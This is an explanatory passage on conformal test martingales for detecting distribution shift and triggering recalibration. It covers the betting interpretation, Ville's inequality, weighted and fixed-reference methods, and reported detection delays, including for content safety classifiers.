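If labels are expensive, a user may prefer to keep the old threshold until there is evidence of a change. A conformal test martingale measures this evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets on p-values. Each new case receives a p-value, which is its rank among earlier cases scaled to between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform, so no betting strategy can make money on average.

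For example, a gambler who expects low p-values can multiply their wealth by 1.5 − p after each case. This factor averages 1 if p is uniform. If a shift brings every p-value down to 0.25, wealth grows by 25% per case and exceeds 100 times its starting value after 21 cases. The user can check after every case and raise an alarm when wealth reaches that multiple of 100, because Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that exchangeable data have at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it.

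An alarm is evidence that the data are no longer exchangeable, but not that coverage has fallen. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the mix of people in medical spending data after the 500th case. Coverage rose above its 90% target, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. Their method, which weights the earlier cases to allow for changes in the inputs, as in the correction for covariate shift, did not.

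A monitor that ranks true-class scores needs the label of every case it monitors, while one that ranks a feature of the inputs needs no labels but can't detect a pure concept shift, such as the swap of a and c for input 3. Prinster and colleagues run both monitors together. If only the monitor that uses labels raises an alarm, they infer a concept shift. If both do, they infer a change in the inputs too extreme for the weights to correct. The alarms are useful evidence of the type of shift but not proof, because the input monitor may have missed a change and real shifts often combine a concept shift with a change in the inputs.

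Monitoring how often the prediction sets miss the true label checks coverage more directly, but it took longer to detect a change in their tests. On three datasets with concept shifts and a 1% limit on false alarms, their martingales needed 116 to 190 labelled cases on average, while a sequential test of the error rate needed 537 to 803. The martingales use the rank of each score, which shows how unusual the score was and not only whether the set missed the label.

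Alarms can come much later if the data were stable for a long time before the shift. One reason is that a standard martingale ranks each case among all earlier ones, so cases from after the shift join the comparison group and make later ones look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains this problem and instead compares every case with a fixed reference sample. The ranks are then no longer independent, but the paper derives the exact distribution of the next rank given the earlier ones, which keeps the limit on false alarms valid.

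Losses during the stable period also delay an alarm. If the gambler above has only a hundredth of the initial wealth left when the shift begins, reaching the alarm level takes 42 cases instead of 21. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) divide the initial wealth among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so that one of them starts just after the shift with no losses to recover. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the length of the stable period. Liu and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for any method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

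They tested this on the entropy of an image classifier's predictions, which requires no labels. After 8,000 clean ImageNet images, they switched to severely corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay before the alarm was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier martingale that also used a fixed reference sample. Even with the shorter delay, if coverage had fallen to 30%, about 36 of the 51 prediction sets would have missed the true label.

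The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a martingale on four classifiers that screen text for harmful content. It raised false alarms in at most 1% of streams without a shift. At one setting, it detected every shift for classifiers built on encoders (language models that read a whole text at once), but only 57% to 77% of shifts for those built on decoders (which generate text word by word).

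An alarm also doesn't show when the shift began. The most recent labelled cases may include some from before the shift, so recalibrating only on cases that arrive after the alarm is safer.
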